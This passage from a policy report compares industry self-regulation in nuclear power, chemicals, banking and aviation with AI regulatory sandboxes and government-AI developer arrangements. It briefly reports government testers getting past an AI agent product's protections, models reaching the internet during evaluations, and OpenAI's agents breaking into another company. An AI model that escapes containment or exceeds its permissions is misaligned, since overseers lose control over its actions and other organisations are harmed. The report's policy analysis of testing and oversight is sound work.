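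INPO's effect is also hard to separate from other causes. The NRC tightened its rules after the accident, and every nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, credits the utilities' safety culture, the NRC, INPO and a change in the NRC's approach to risk. Official accounts are not fully independent either. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which other countries review, lists both the NRC and INPO as preparers.

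Some plants did badly despite belonging to INPO. From the autumn of 2015, the NRC ranked the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts one step above an ordered shutdown, and it required 12,000 hours of inspection in a single year, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Years of issues at Pilgrim nuclear plant*. The case suggests that peer pressure doesn't reform every weak plant and that a regulator still has to find and deal with the rest.

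### Why Responsible Care disappointed

The US chemical industry also acted after a disaster. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

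Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices on topics such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. Each firm set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a form signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

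King and Lenox tested whether this worked, using emissions that 3,606 plants had reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous substances counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then calculated how much a plant of a given size and product would normally emit, and subtracted this from what it actually emitted:

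*relative emissions* = *actual emissions* − *emissions expected for the plant's size and industry sector*

King and Lenox counted a firm as improving if its relative emissions fell. Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members, even though they had started out dirtier than comparable firms and so should have had more easy improvements to make. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms, partly because this version of the test relied only on firms that joined or left during the period. They are therefore cautious about concluding that Responsible Care made members worse, but more confident that it did not make them improve faster.

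The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the decade, but the improvement sped up after 1990 mainly among non-members. Without a comparison group, the association could have presented the decline as its own achievement. Responsible Care may have helped non-members indirectly, since it asked members to assist their suppliers and customers and may have drawn public attention to firms that stayed out. If so, comparing members with non-members understates its benefit. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

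*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three general problems with schemes like this. Firms with poor records may join to improve their image, members may do less than they promised, and firms that contribute nothing may benefit from the industry's better reputation. Firms can do all three more easily when nobody outside the firm checks what it has done.

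In two later studies, published in 2013, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger examined plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for which firms chose to join. They estimated that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than similar non-member plants, but that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by 69%. The exact figures are uncertain because they depend on assumptions about why firms joined. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the firm's own plant and injures its own staff, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

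The association later added outside checks. A spokesman told the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the codes with a modern management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. It then required outside certification of members' management systems. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King partly credits the research for the reform and writes that it helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". His judgement is about the programme as a whole, and certification does not guarantee that a firm pollutes less, because the auditor confirms that the firm has procedures and follows them.

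Government scrutiny seems to help firms keep their promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because plants that commit under threat mainly want the threat to go away.

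Short and Toffel also found that plants with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to follow through. Those are the plants a regulator most needs to change, so the study supports using self-regulation alongside ordinary enforcement rather than in place of it.

### Did the banks write Basel II?

A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under the first Basel Accord, a 1988 agreement between international banking supervisors, a bank needed capital equal to 8% of most loans to companies, however risky the borrower. Basel II, published in 2004, let large banks use their own risk models if their supervisors approved. The bank estimated each borrower's chance of default and, in the advanced version, how much the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted. A formula then turned these estimates into a capital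 requirement.

For example, a bank might hold a $100 million loan to a large company, with two and a half years to run, on which it would lose 45% in a default. If the bank's model put the chance of default at 1% a year, the basic formula required about $7.4 million of capital. At 0.5%, the requirement fell to about $5.6 million. Banks therefore gained from optimistic models, and supervisors had to check models that the banks understood better.

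Lall (2009) argues that Basel II was an underlying cause of the financial crisis and attributes its failure to regulatory capture. On this account, the Institute of International Finance, an association of the world's largest banks, had early and close access to the Basel Committee, the group of supervisors that drafted the rules. The Institute pressed for the use of internal models, and the Committee adopted them. Smaller banks and other groups had less influence because they arrived after the Committee had made the main choices.

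The claim about the crisis is the weaker part of this argument. The largest US commercial banks had not yet moved to Basel II when the crisis began in 2007, and European banks had only just started. Supervisors also had their own reasons to change the 1988 rules, which had encouraged banks to lend to riskier borrowers by requiring no more capital for them than for safe ones. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires more than evidence that banks wanted the change and benefited from it.

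*Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young, 2010) examines when the banking industry's campaigns on Basel II between 1998 and 2004 succeeded. *Transnational regulatory capture* (Young, 2012) concludes that the industry's influence was uneven. Banks' lobbyists had easy access to the Basel Committee but did not reliably get what they wanted, so judging their success by their access would overestimate it.

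More recent evidence shows influence working through national supervisors. *The political economy of financial regulation* finds, using leaked voting records from the Basel Committee, that a regulator's probability of opposing a proposal rose by 30% if its country's leading bank opposed it. This could be capture, though a regulator and a bank may also oppose the same rule because both expect it to harm the national economy. The Committee later limited the advantage of internal models. Under reforms agreed in 2017, a bank's models can reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, to no less than 72.5% of the standard method's figure.

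### Which conditions survive a case that does not fit?

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from aviation and nuclear power. Both industries became safer, so we can't tell which of their shared features mattered without a contrasting case such as Responsible Care.

| Possible condition | CAST | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
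|---|---|---|---|
| Shared incident data | Yes, from nearly all airlines | Yes, from every plant | Informal exchange at meetings |
| Measured outcomes | Accident risk | Unplanned events and reliability | Public emissions data, but no targets in the codes |
| Sanctions by the group | None | Poor ratings seen by peers, higher premiums | Expulsion in theory |
| Enforcement backstop | FAA inspectors follow up | NRC, which INPO can alert | Pollution law, but separate from the programme |
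| Common reputation | Strong | Strong | Strong |

**A common reputation** brings firms together but does not make them improve. The chemical industry had one of the strongest shared reputations, yet its Responsible Care program did little to reduce pollution. King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what the public thinks, without solving the underlying problem. An airline crash is harder to hide or explain away than a plant's routine emissions.

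**Sanctions by the group** are not essential, since CAST is strictly voluntary and has none. But FAA inspectors check whether airlines have considered the risks that CAST identifies, and may watch an airline more closely if it has not. This outside pressure fits what Short and Toffel found about surveillance.

**Shared incident data** can fail if nobody has to act on it. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. CAST had assigned midair collisions, among other risks, to a team years earlier, and the data contained ample warning. Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds* reports 15,214 times that aircraft came close to each other, 85 of them serious. According to Flying, these incidents involved airliners and helicopters and occurred between October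 2021 and December 2024.

In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation, accident investigator Price (2026) explains why the warnings had so little effect. Pilots and controllers had filed more than 18 reports a year about close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. About half of the helicopters on the route had exceeded its altitude limits at least once. But the data was spread across several systems with different access rules and no standard definition of a close call, and the Army's safety system recorded no near misses in the area.

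A working group had proposed changes to the helicopter route, but the FAA did not adopt them. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates accidents, cited the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. The FAA runs air traffic control as well as regulating airlines, so it was responsible for fixing its own operation. Its guidance required airlines to share hazard information with outsiders, but did not require this of its own air traffic organisation. Price also found that staff feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. The FAA has since moved safety management from five parts of the agency into a single office.

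**Measured outcomes** help only with the failures the measures cover. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC had considered the plant a good performer, and neither its inspections nor INPO's had caught the damage. New technology makes this problem worse. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) defines a transformative change as one whose risks cannot be extrapolated from current data and methods. CAST's method starts from past crashes, so it would have little data on such a change.

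**An enforcement backstop** depends on a regulator that can form its own judgement, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. Boeing and the FAA both belonged to CAST, which dealt mostly with how airlines fly and maintain aircraft. The FAA approved new aircraft designs through a separate process and let Boeing employees do much of the checking. FAA officials did not fully understand the power of new Boeing software that could push the plane's nose down in response to one faulty sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

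After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA had full power to ground the aircraft, but it assessed the risk of another crash and let the aircraft keep flying. Congress later required an independent review of the FAA's method, and the reviewers recommended broad improvements. The FAA would not discuss with them the data used in its 2018 assessment, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. Cooperation on airline operations had not given the FAA an independent view of a manufacturer's design. Supervisors under Basel II faced a similar limit, because their power to reject a bank's model was of little use if they could not tell that the model was too optimistic.

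The cases also suggest a condition missing from the table: the firm itself must suffer when safety fails. An airline loses passengers and aircraft in a crash, and a meltdown can ruin a utility. But chemical emissions mostly harm neighbours, and a bank's shareholders keep the profits from thin capital while taxpayers may have to cover the worst losses. This condition would explain why Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution. It is not enough by itself, though. The MAX crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars, and the prospect of such losses had not stopped it from selling an aircraft with a dangerous design.

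## What have regulatory sandboxes for AI shown so far?

The few regulatory sandboxes for AI that have finished their work mostly clarified what the law requires. There is little evidence that the systems they examined went on to cause less harm, and the known projects involved ordinary applications rather than frontier AI. A sandbox could help regulators understand the technology they oversee, because an authority gets to examine a system before the provider sells it. The US aviation regulator had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, but its officials did not fully understand the software that made it dangerous.

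### Why a small test reveals less about AI

When Laka tested its bicycle insurance, customers could lose money, but a cap on premiums limited the loss, and one regulator was in charge. Testing an AI tool that screens job applications is different. Nobody can refund an applicant for a job that went to someone else, and the applicant may never learn that software was responsible. The data protection authority is responsible for the applicants' records, and an equality body is responsible for discrimination. The supplier may also retrain the tool after the test, leaving employers with a version the authority never saw.

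A small test limits the harm but also makes it harder to detect. Suppose the tool screens 500 applicants, 50 of them from a minority. It passes 30% of the majority but only 20% of equally qualified minority applicants, so on average 10 of the 50 pass instead of 15. In about six out of ten such tests, the difference would not reach the usual standard of statistical significance. The testers could run the tool on thousands of past or invented applications instead, though these may not resemble the ones it will screen later.

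They would also have to choose what to measure. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) notes that tests of AI systems are not standardised, so two sandboxes could examine the same hiring tool and get results that can't be compared. The paper distinguishes a core sandbox, which offers legal guidance, from an extended one, which adds technical tests of qualities such as accuracy, bias and security. A regulator can run a core sandbox alone but needs technical experts for an extended one.

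### What the EU offers participants

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires each of the 27 member states to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with others, or to join an existing one that gives equivalent coverage. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, as the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* shows.

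A company in the sandbox agrees on a test plan with the national authority, which then advises and supervises it. If the company follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, no authority may fine it for breaking the AI Act. It avoids fines under another law, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance. People harmed by the test can still sue. The authority can also suspend a test, permanently if necessary, when nobody can find an effective way to reduce a significant risk.

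Many fintech sandboxes went further and relaxed rules. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, says this is because financial regulators were helping firms through rules written before their products existed, whereas the EU wrote the AI Act for AI and wants sandboxes to help firms comply with it. Buscemi and colleagues think authorities could grant temporary exemptions, for example from record-keeping duties, but Article 57 does not mention any.

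When a provider leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The report can help with the conformity assessment, which a provider must complete before selling a high-risk system to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Some providers do the assessment themselves, and others go to a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products. A notified body must take the exit report "positively into account" and speed up its work "to a reasonable extent", but it can still reach a different conclusion.

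If a provider follows official European technical standards, the law presumes that its system complies. Ahern reports a proposal to give sandbox graduates the same presumption, so that they would not have to prove compliance twice. The EU was probably right to withhold it, because it would make riskwashing easier.

Outsiders may learn little from these reports, since an authority can publish one only if the provider agrees. But the Act requires each authority to publish an annual account, or a summary of it, covering incidents and lessons. The first is due a year after a sandbox opens, so a country that opens its sandbox right at the new deadline need not publish one until August 2028.

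### How many sandboxes are running?

Ahern examined public plans in June 2025 and found one AI Act sandbox in operation, in Spain. Five other countries were actively preparing one, four had declared firm intentions and 16 had no detailed public plans. The lists omit Greece, so they cover 26 of the 27 member states. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) still counted only one in May 2026, when negotiators agreed to postpone the deadline.

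The number of AI sandboxes depends on the definition. Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) describes Denmark's sandbox as operational. Luxembourg's data protection authority runs one that takes AI projects for 9 to 18 months, according to OECD's *Sandkëscht* (2026). Ahern treats such schemes as useful experience for an AI Act sandbox, not as AI Act sandboxes themselves. Spain closed its first round in June 2026 and planned new ones, so the count of one AI Act sandbox may have changed since. The AI Office, the European Commission body that helps enforce the Act, must keep a public list of sandboxes.

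### Eleven systems in Spain

Spain received 44 applications for its sandbox and selected 12 high-risk systems, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service (2026). They included tools for rating borrowers, checking people's ages, recognising faces, comparing job applications with a vacancy, transcribing emergency calls and warning early of incidents in crowds. Testing opened in April 2025. The companies first received training on their legal duties, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally checked them against the Act.

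Eleven systems completed Spain's AI sandbox (Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox*, 2026). The most useful output was a set of compliance guides, which Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), published in December 2025 and planned to update after the Omnibus. Companies that never entered the sandbox can also use the guides, so the benefit could reach far beyond the 11 systems.

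The companies may well have changed their systems in the second phase, but when the ministry announced the results, it gave no figures on what they changed and did not explain what had happened to the twelfth system. AESIA could fill this gap with little effort by publishing how many of the Act's requirements each system met on entry and on exit, which would measure changes in practice but not harm.

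Germany's network regulator, its federal data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse simulated an AI sandbox to test the conditions for implementing one (ZEVEDI, 2026). Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026) predicts that the results will help participating companies write their technical documentation and may significantly speed up their conformity assessments. Derechos Digitales (2025), a digital rights organisation, reviewed AI sandboxes in several countries and found that most paid little attention to human rights.

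Evaluation of sandboxes may improve. On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed common principles for sandboxes in all fields, which encourage joint guidance on evaluation, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles are a recommendation, so no country has to follow them. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, reads the Commission's draft as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Evaluators who share that aim could easily measure how much time companies save but not how the companies' systems affect people.

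### Why the companies that matter may stay away

Ahern identifies problems of capacity, coordination and attractiveness. An authority needs people who understand the technology, product safety and fundamental rights, and a hands-on sandbox takes up much of their time. Most of the countries furthest ahead with AI sandboxes in 2025 had already run a fintech sandbox, compared with about half of those without detailed plans, which suggests that experience helps.

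Coordination is difficult because 27 countries may interpret the same rule differently. A company could then choose the most lenient sandbox and use its exit report elsewhere, which Ahern calls sandbox arbitrage. The Commission can limit this with common rules, and it published a draft in December 2025. But according to the European Parliament briefing *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), it had still not adopted them by spring 2026, so countries had to design their sandboxes and recruit and train staff on their own.

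Third, a company may gain too little from taking part. It has to show trade secrets to officials who may also be dealing with its competitors, and who may stop the test if they find a serious flaw. It gets no waiver or presumption of compliance in return, and it can seek advice elsewhere, such as from the AI Office's help desk or private testing firms. The Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which makes the sandbox's protection from fines less valuable for now.

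Small companies without their own lawyers have the most to gain from a sandbox, and the 44 applications to Spain's show some demand. Large developers have less need for one because they can afford legal advice and their own tests. Those that suspect their system has a dangerous flaw have a further reason to stay out, so a voluntary sandbox is poorly suited to finding risks that companies would rather not reveal.

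### A Norwegian model that stayed out of use

The UK and Norway opened sandboxes under data protection law before the AI Act existed. The UK Information Commissioner's Office launched its sandbox in 2019 and accepts many uses of personal data, whether or not they involve AI. One early participant, the identity-checking company Onfido, used the sandbox to work on bias in facial recognition. Norway's authority, Datatilsynet, built its sandbox for AI projects and chose four from 25 applications in its first round. Both authorities have published exit reports, so outsiders can follow their reasoning.

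One of the first Norwegian projects came from NAV, the country's labour and welfare agency. When an employee has been on sick leave for several months, NAV has to decide whether to call a meeting with the employee and the employer. Many of these meetings turn out to be unnecessary because the employee is about to return to work. NAV wanted a machine-learning model to predict how long each absence would last, to help its staff decide which meetings to call.

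NAV and Datatilsynet examined whether NAV could legally build and use the model, and how it could make the predictions fair and explain them. They considered using the model separately from training it. NAV's existing duties gave it a legal basis for using the model to help a caseworker decide about a current claimant. The legal basis for training was more doubtful, because training required sensitive records about many people whose cases were already closed. The law that let NAV handle those people's claims did not clearly allow it to reuse their data to build a model. Datatilsynet said a clearer legal basis was needed, which only lawmakers could provide, and NAV kept the model out of use.

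This is better evidence than a count of completed projects, because the sandbox answered a specific question and the answer affected what a public agency did. NAV already had doubts before it entered, and Datatilsynet turned that general worry into a precise one that other agencies could check in their own projects. But if the model worked, the result also meant that employees and employers went on attending meetings they did not need.

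### Live tests in Britain and Utah

The FCA has created two schemes for AI in finance. The Supercharged Sandbox, which opened in October 2025 with the chipmaker Nvidia, gives companies computing power, data and tools for early experiments. AI Live Testing is for companies whose systems are nearly ready for customers, and its first participants included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The early experiments can show whether an idea works technically, while live testing is more likely to show how customers respond and whether staff notice the system's mistakes. Both schemes aim to help companies adopt AI safely, so an evaluation that only counted product launches would not measure safety.

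In October 2025, the UK government proposed a broader scheme, the AI Growth Lab, in which companies in fields such as healthcare and transport could test AI while the government temporarily changed or suspended particular rules. The proposal ruled out weakening certain protections, including those for safety and fundamental rights. The lab could produce evidence that the EU's sandboxes cannot, by comparing outcomes with and without a rule. It would also expose people to more risk if the rule turned out to be necessary.

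Several US states have also adopted or proposed sandboxes. IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025), a survey by an association of privacy professionals, lists Delaware's scheme as approved and Oklahoma's as proposed. Utah has gone further and relaxed state rules during trials through agreements with individual companies. Under one agreement, announced in January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic renews routine prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The trial excludes drugs with a high potential for abuse, and doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

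Those checks are a real safeguard, but a small trial can miss a low rate of serious errors. If doctors find none in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would mean up to 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. Utah would need to keep checking a sample after the first 250 to rule out a rate that low.

### Could a sandbox test a frontier model?

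None of these projects set out to test a frontier model for a severe risk, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Some involved systems that could do serious damage if they failed, including a Spanish system for protecting data in electricity distribution. But the authorities were examining particular uses of AI, and a frontier model has more uses than anyone can list in a test plan. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) contrasts recent warnings by people inside AI companies about human extinction with an AI Act that regulates AI as a product and relies on experimentation.

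The Omnibus lets the AI Office run its own sandbox for systems under its direct supervision, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A frontier developer could therefore bring in an assistant or an agent before launch. But participation would be voluntary, smaller companies would have priority, and the sandbox would cover the finished system. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before it has a product to test, and some of the most serious risks could arise during that time.

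The sandbox format itself is a larger obstacle. Limiting the number of customers and the length of the test works well when failures are fairly common, cause limited harm and become visible quickly. Severe failures may be too rare to appear in a small test, and the Utah figures suggest that even ordinary errors may be. And if a single failure could cause a catastrophe, stopping the test afterward would be too late. An authority would have to test for dangerous abilities in isolation from real customers, which is closer to what government AI institutes do than to anything these sandboxes have tried.

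A sandbox could still examine how a frontier model behaves in one job. A bank might give an AI agent access to a copy of its payment system, and supervisors could watch whether the agent stayed within its permissions and whether staff could stop it without blocking other payments. This would test the bank's controls as well as the model. The findings would hold only for that version of the model with those permissions, so the exit report should expire when either changes.

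## What have forums between governments and frontier AI developers achieved?

Technical testing by government AI institutes has found security flaws in frontier AI systems, and the developers have fixed them. This is the best-documented achievement of any arrangement between governments and these companies, and it came from testing rather than discussion. Nobody has shown that the arrangements reduced harm. Outside the European Union, nearly all of them depend on a company's consent, which mattered in July 2026 when OpenAI's own agents broke into another company.

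### What can governments see and compel?

| Arrangement | What the public side can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | What the companies choose to publish | Nothing |
| US AI Safety Institute Consortium | What members contribute to guidance | Nothing |
| Testing agreements with the US and UK institutes | Models, sometimes before release or with safeguards turned off | Nothing |
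| EU code of practice, with the AI Act behind it | Safety frameworks, model reports and serious incidents | Documents, access for evaluation, changes to a model, fines |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Models, for up to 30 days before selected partners get them | Nothing |
| White House accord of September 2026 | What the companies choose to report | Nothing |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. No government has a seat, so it is a form of self-regulation. The forum publishes reports on how its members test models and helps to fund safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This agreement is an output, and to judge whether it has changed practice, outsiders would need to know how many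 warnings passed between members and what the recipients did about them, as with the cyber schemes.

The US AI Safety Institute launched its consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including companies, universities and civil society groups. Its membership was broader than that of the UK's financial AI forums, which had no consumer organisations. Its task was to help the institute write guidance, for example on how to test models for dangerous abilities. A group that large was better suited to general guidance than to finding faults in one company's model.

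A new government then changed the consortium's purpose, and members had no power to enforce the original plan. In March 2025 Wired reported that the institute's parent agency had sent members a new agreement, which dropped references to AI safety and fairness and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it towards national security risks and industry standards.

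### Flaws that government testers found

The institutes' testing was less affected by this change than the consortium's agenda was. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in August 2024 to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. It tested one model from each company that autumn, jointly with its UK counterpart, AISI. *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's briefing from June 2026, reports that CAISI had recently expanded its agreements (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026).

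In the clearest case of a repair, OpenAI reports that in 2025 CAISI found security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. Together, these weaknesses let testers get past the product's protections in about half of their attempts. CAISI reported the weaknesses immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

AISI works with OpenAI more continuously. brainai-pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes weekly tests, starting that May, of the safeguards meant to stop people using OpenAI's models for biological attacks. The testers could use tools that the public could not. Anthropic published a similar account in September 2025. It redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a weakness, because a patch would have left related weaknesses open.

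In these cases officials found risks that the companies had missed, and the companies made specific changes in response. Few of the forums in finance have comparable evidence of results. OpenAI also fixed ChatGPT Agent far faster than banks complete the repairs that follow a CBEST test, which supervisors may track for a year, though changing one product is easier than changing a bank's whole network. It is harder to say whether the changes made anyone safer, because nobody knows if an attacker would have found the same weaknesses.

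The developers published these accounts themselves and have an interest in showing that cooperation works. A quick repair also costs a developer little and protects its product. The cases don't show what would happen if an institute found a danger that a developer could remove only by delaying a profitable launch. An institute with a voluntary agreement could advise a delay, but is not a supervisor and could not order one.

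Testing can also create risks. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models accessed the public internet during evaluations run by outside organizations. In one, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the model would face conditions closer to a real attacker's, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the model's full ability. In another, a private testing company had meant to keep the model isolated. More realistic tests show more about what a model can do, but they also give the model more opportunity to do harm.

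### How company policies became official commitments

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI published policies that linked dangerous abilities in a model to stronger safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish similar frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. For the leading companies, the promise largely formalized what they already did. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks only in February 2025, as the deadline arrived, which suggests that the promise got slower companies to at least publish a framework. Companies write their own frameworks, however, so they may still set a low standard, and the Seoul commitments had no penalty for ignoring it.

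The EU's code of practice gave such frameworks legal backing. The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act states these duties briefly and leaves the detail to the code.

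The European Commission's AI Office began the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in September 2024. Almost 1,000 participants registered, including companies, researchers, rightsholders and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and wrote the text. Participants commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version was due in May but appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect.

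Everyone could comment on the code, but model providers also attended separate workshops with the experts. Campaign groups such as Corporate Europe Observatory criticised this as privileged treatment. The AI Office could reply that providers were the ones who would have to follow the code and knew best what was technically possible. This is the usual argument for co-regulation, but relying on providers' knowledge carries a common risk of informational capture.

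### Who gained and who lost in the drafts?

Groups concerned with discrimination lost the most visible dispute. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk that every signatory would have to assess. By the third draft, discrimination had moved to a list of risks for companies to consider. The final code names four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over which of these to analyse in depth.

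The third draft also relaxed some of the requirements for companies to avoid training on copyright-infringing material, and a coalition of European rightsholders complained that the final measures did not address its main concerns. The code does commit companies to name a contact for complaints and to follow machine-readable instructions not to crawl a site.

Advocates of stronger safety checks kept more of what they had asked for. Under the final code, a provider of a model with systemic risk should generally have independent outsiders evaluate the model. Exceptions include models similar to one already shown to be safe and cases where the provider looked for a qualified evaluator but couldn't find one. The AI Office receives the provider's full safety framework and a report on each model. The public gets only summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

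Some of these changes clearly moved towards what companies wanted. To judge whether they amount to capture, Carpenter and Moss would also ask whether they harmed the public interest. Companies argued that discrimination depends mostly on how someone uses a model, which other parts of the Act already cover. That argument is reasonable for a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model, but less so for a bias that the model brings to every product built on it. The final text is still much more demanding than the Seoul commitments, so strong capture is an implausible description.

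### What does signing change?

More than two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on copyright and transparency. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A company that refuses to sign the code has the same duties under the Act, but it has to show by some other means that it meets them. The Commission has said that such a company may also face more requests for information. A signatory can point to the code as evidence of compliance, though this protects it less than the legal presumption of compliance that comes with official European standards.

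The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission had promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith.

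The code therefore comes closer than the other arrangements to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, in which companies write their own rules and the state enforces them. The main difference is that a company that breaches its own safety framework does not automatically break the law. By December 2026 the enforcement powers were four months old, so it was too early to tell whether they would lead companies to make costly changes.

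### How 90 days of access became 30

In the US, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to PPC Land (2026), Trump's own order of 2 June 2026 is based on the same idea, that the government should be able to examine powerful models before the public can use them. But Trump's order made participation voluntary.

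The access period also became shorter. A draft that Politico published on 22 May proposed a 90-day review window. Newsday (2026) reports that Trump postponed the signing over concerns that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. PPC Land cites pushback from industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI. The signed order provides for up to 30 days, and Defense One covered it under the headline *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

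Under the order, agencies develop a secret benchmark for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can ask the government whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Latham & Watkins point out that this is earlier than a review before public release would be. The order also rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence.

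Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 clearly benefits industry, but its effect on safety depends on how long a useful test takes. Suppose officials need three weeks to find a serious flaw and the developer needs two weeks to repair it. A 30-day window would end before anyone could test the repair, while a 90-day window would leave almost eight weeks. If the same test took five days, 30 days would be enough. OpenAI's one-day repair shows that some flaws fit easily within the shorter window, but it is little evidence of how long the most difficult ones take.

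The agencies had until 1 August to write the detailed terms. On 9 September, 28 organisations complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that these terms were still confidential. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for security reasons, but wanted it to publish the scheme's standards, structure and requirements. They also warned that terms known only to the largest companies could disadvantage smaller laboratories and enable regulatory capture.

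The coalition had the better argument about procedure. A secret benchmark could stop developers from tuning a model to score just below the threshold. Secrecy about who may take part or what officials do with their findings has no such benefit, and it stops outsiders from checking how many developers participated or whether any of them fixed a flaw.

### The Hugging Face break-in

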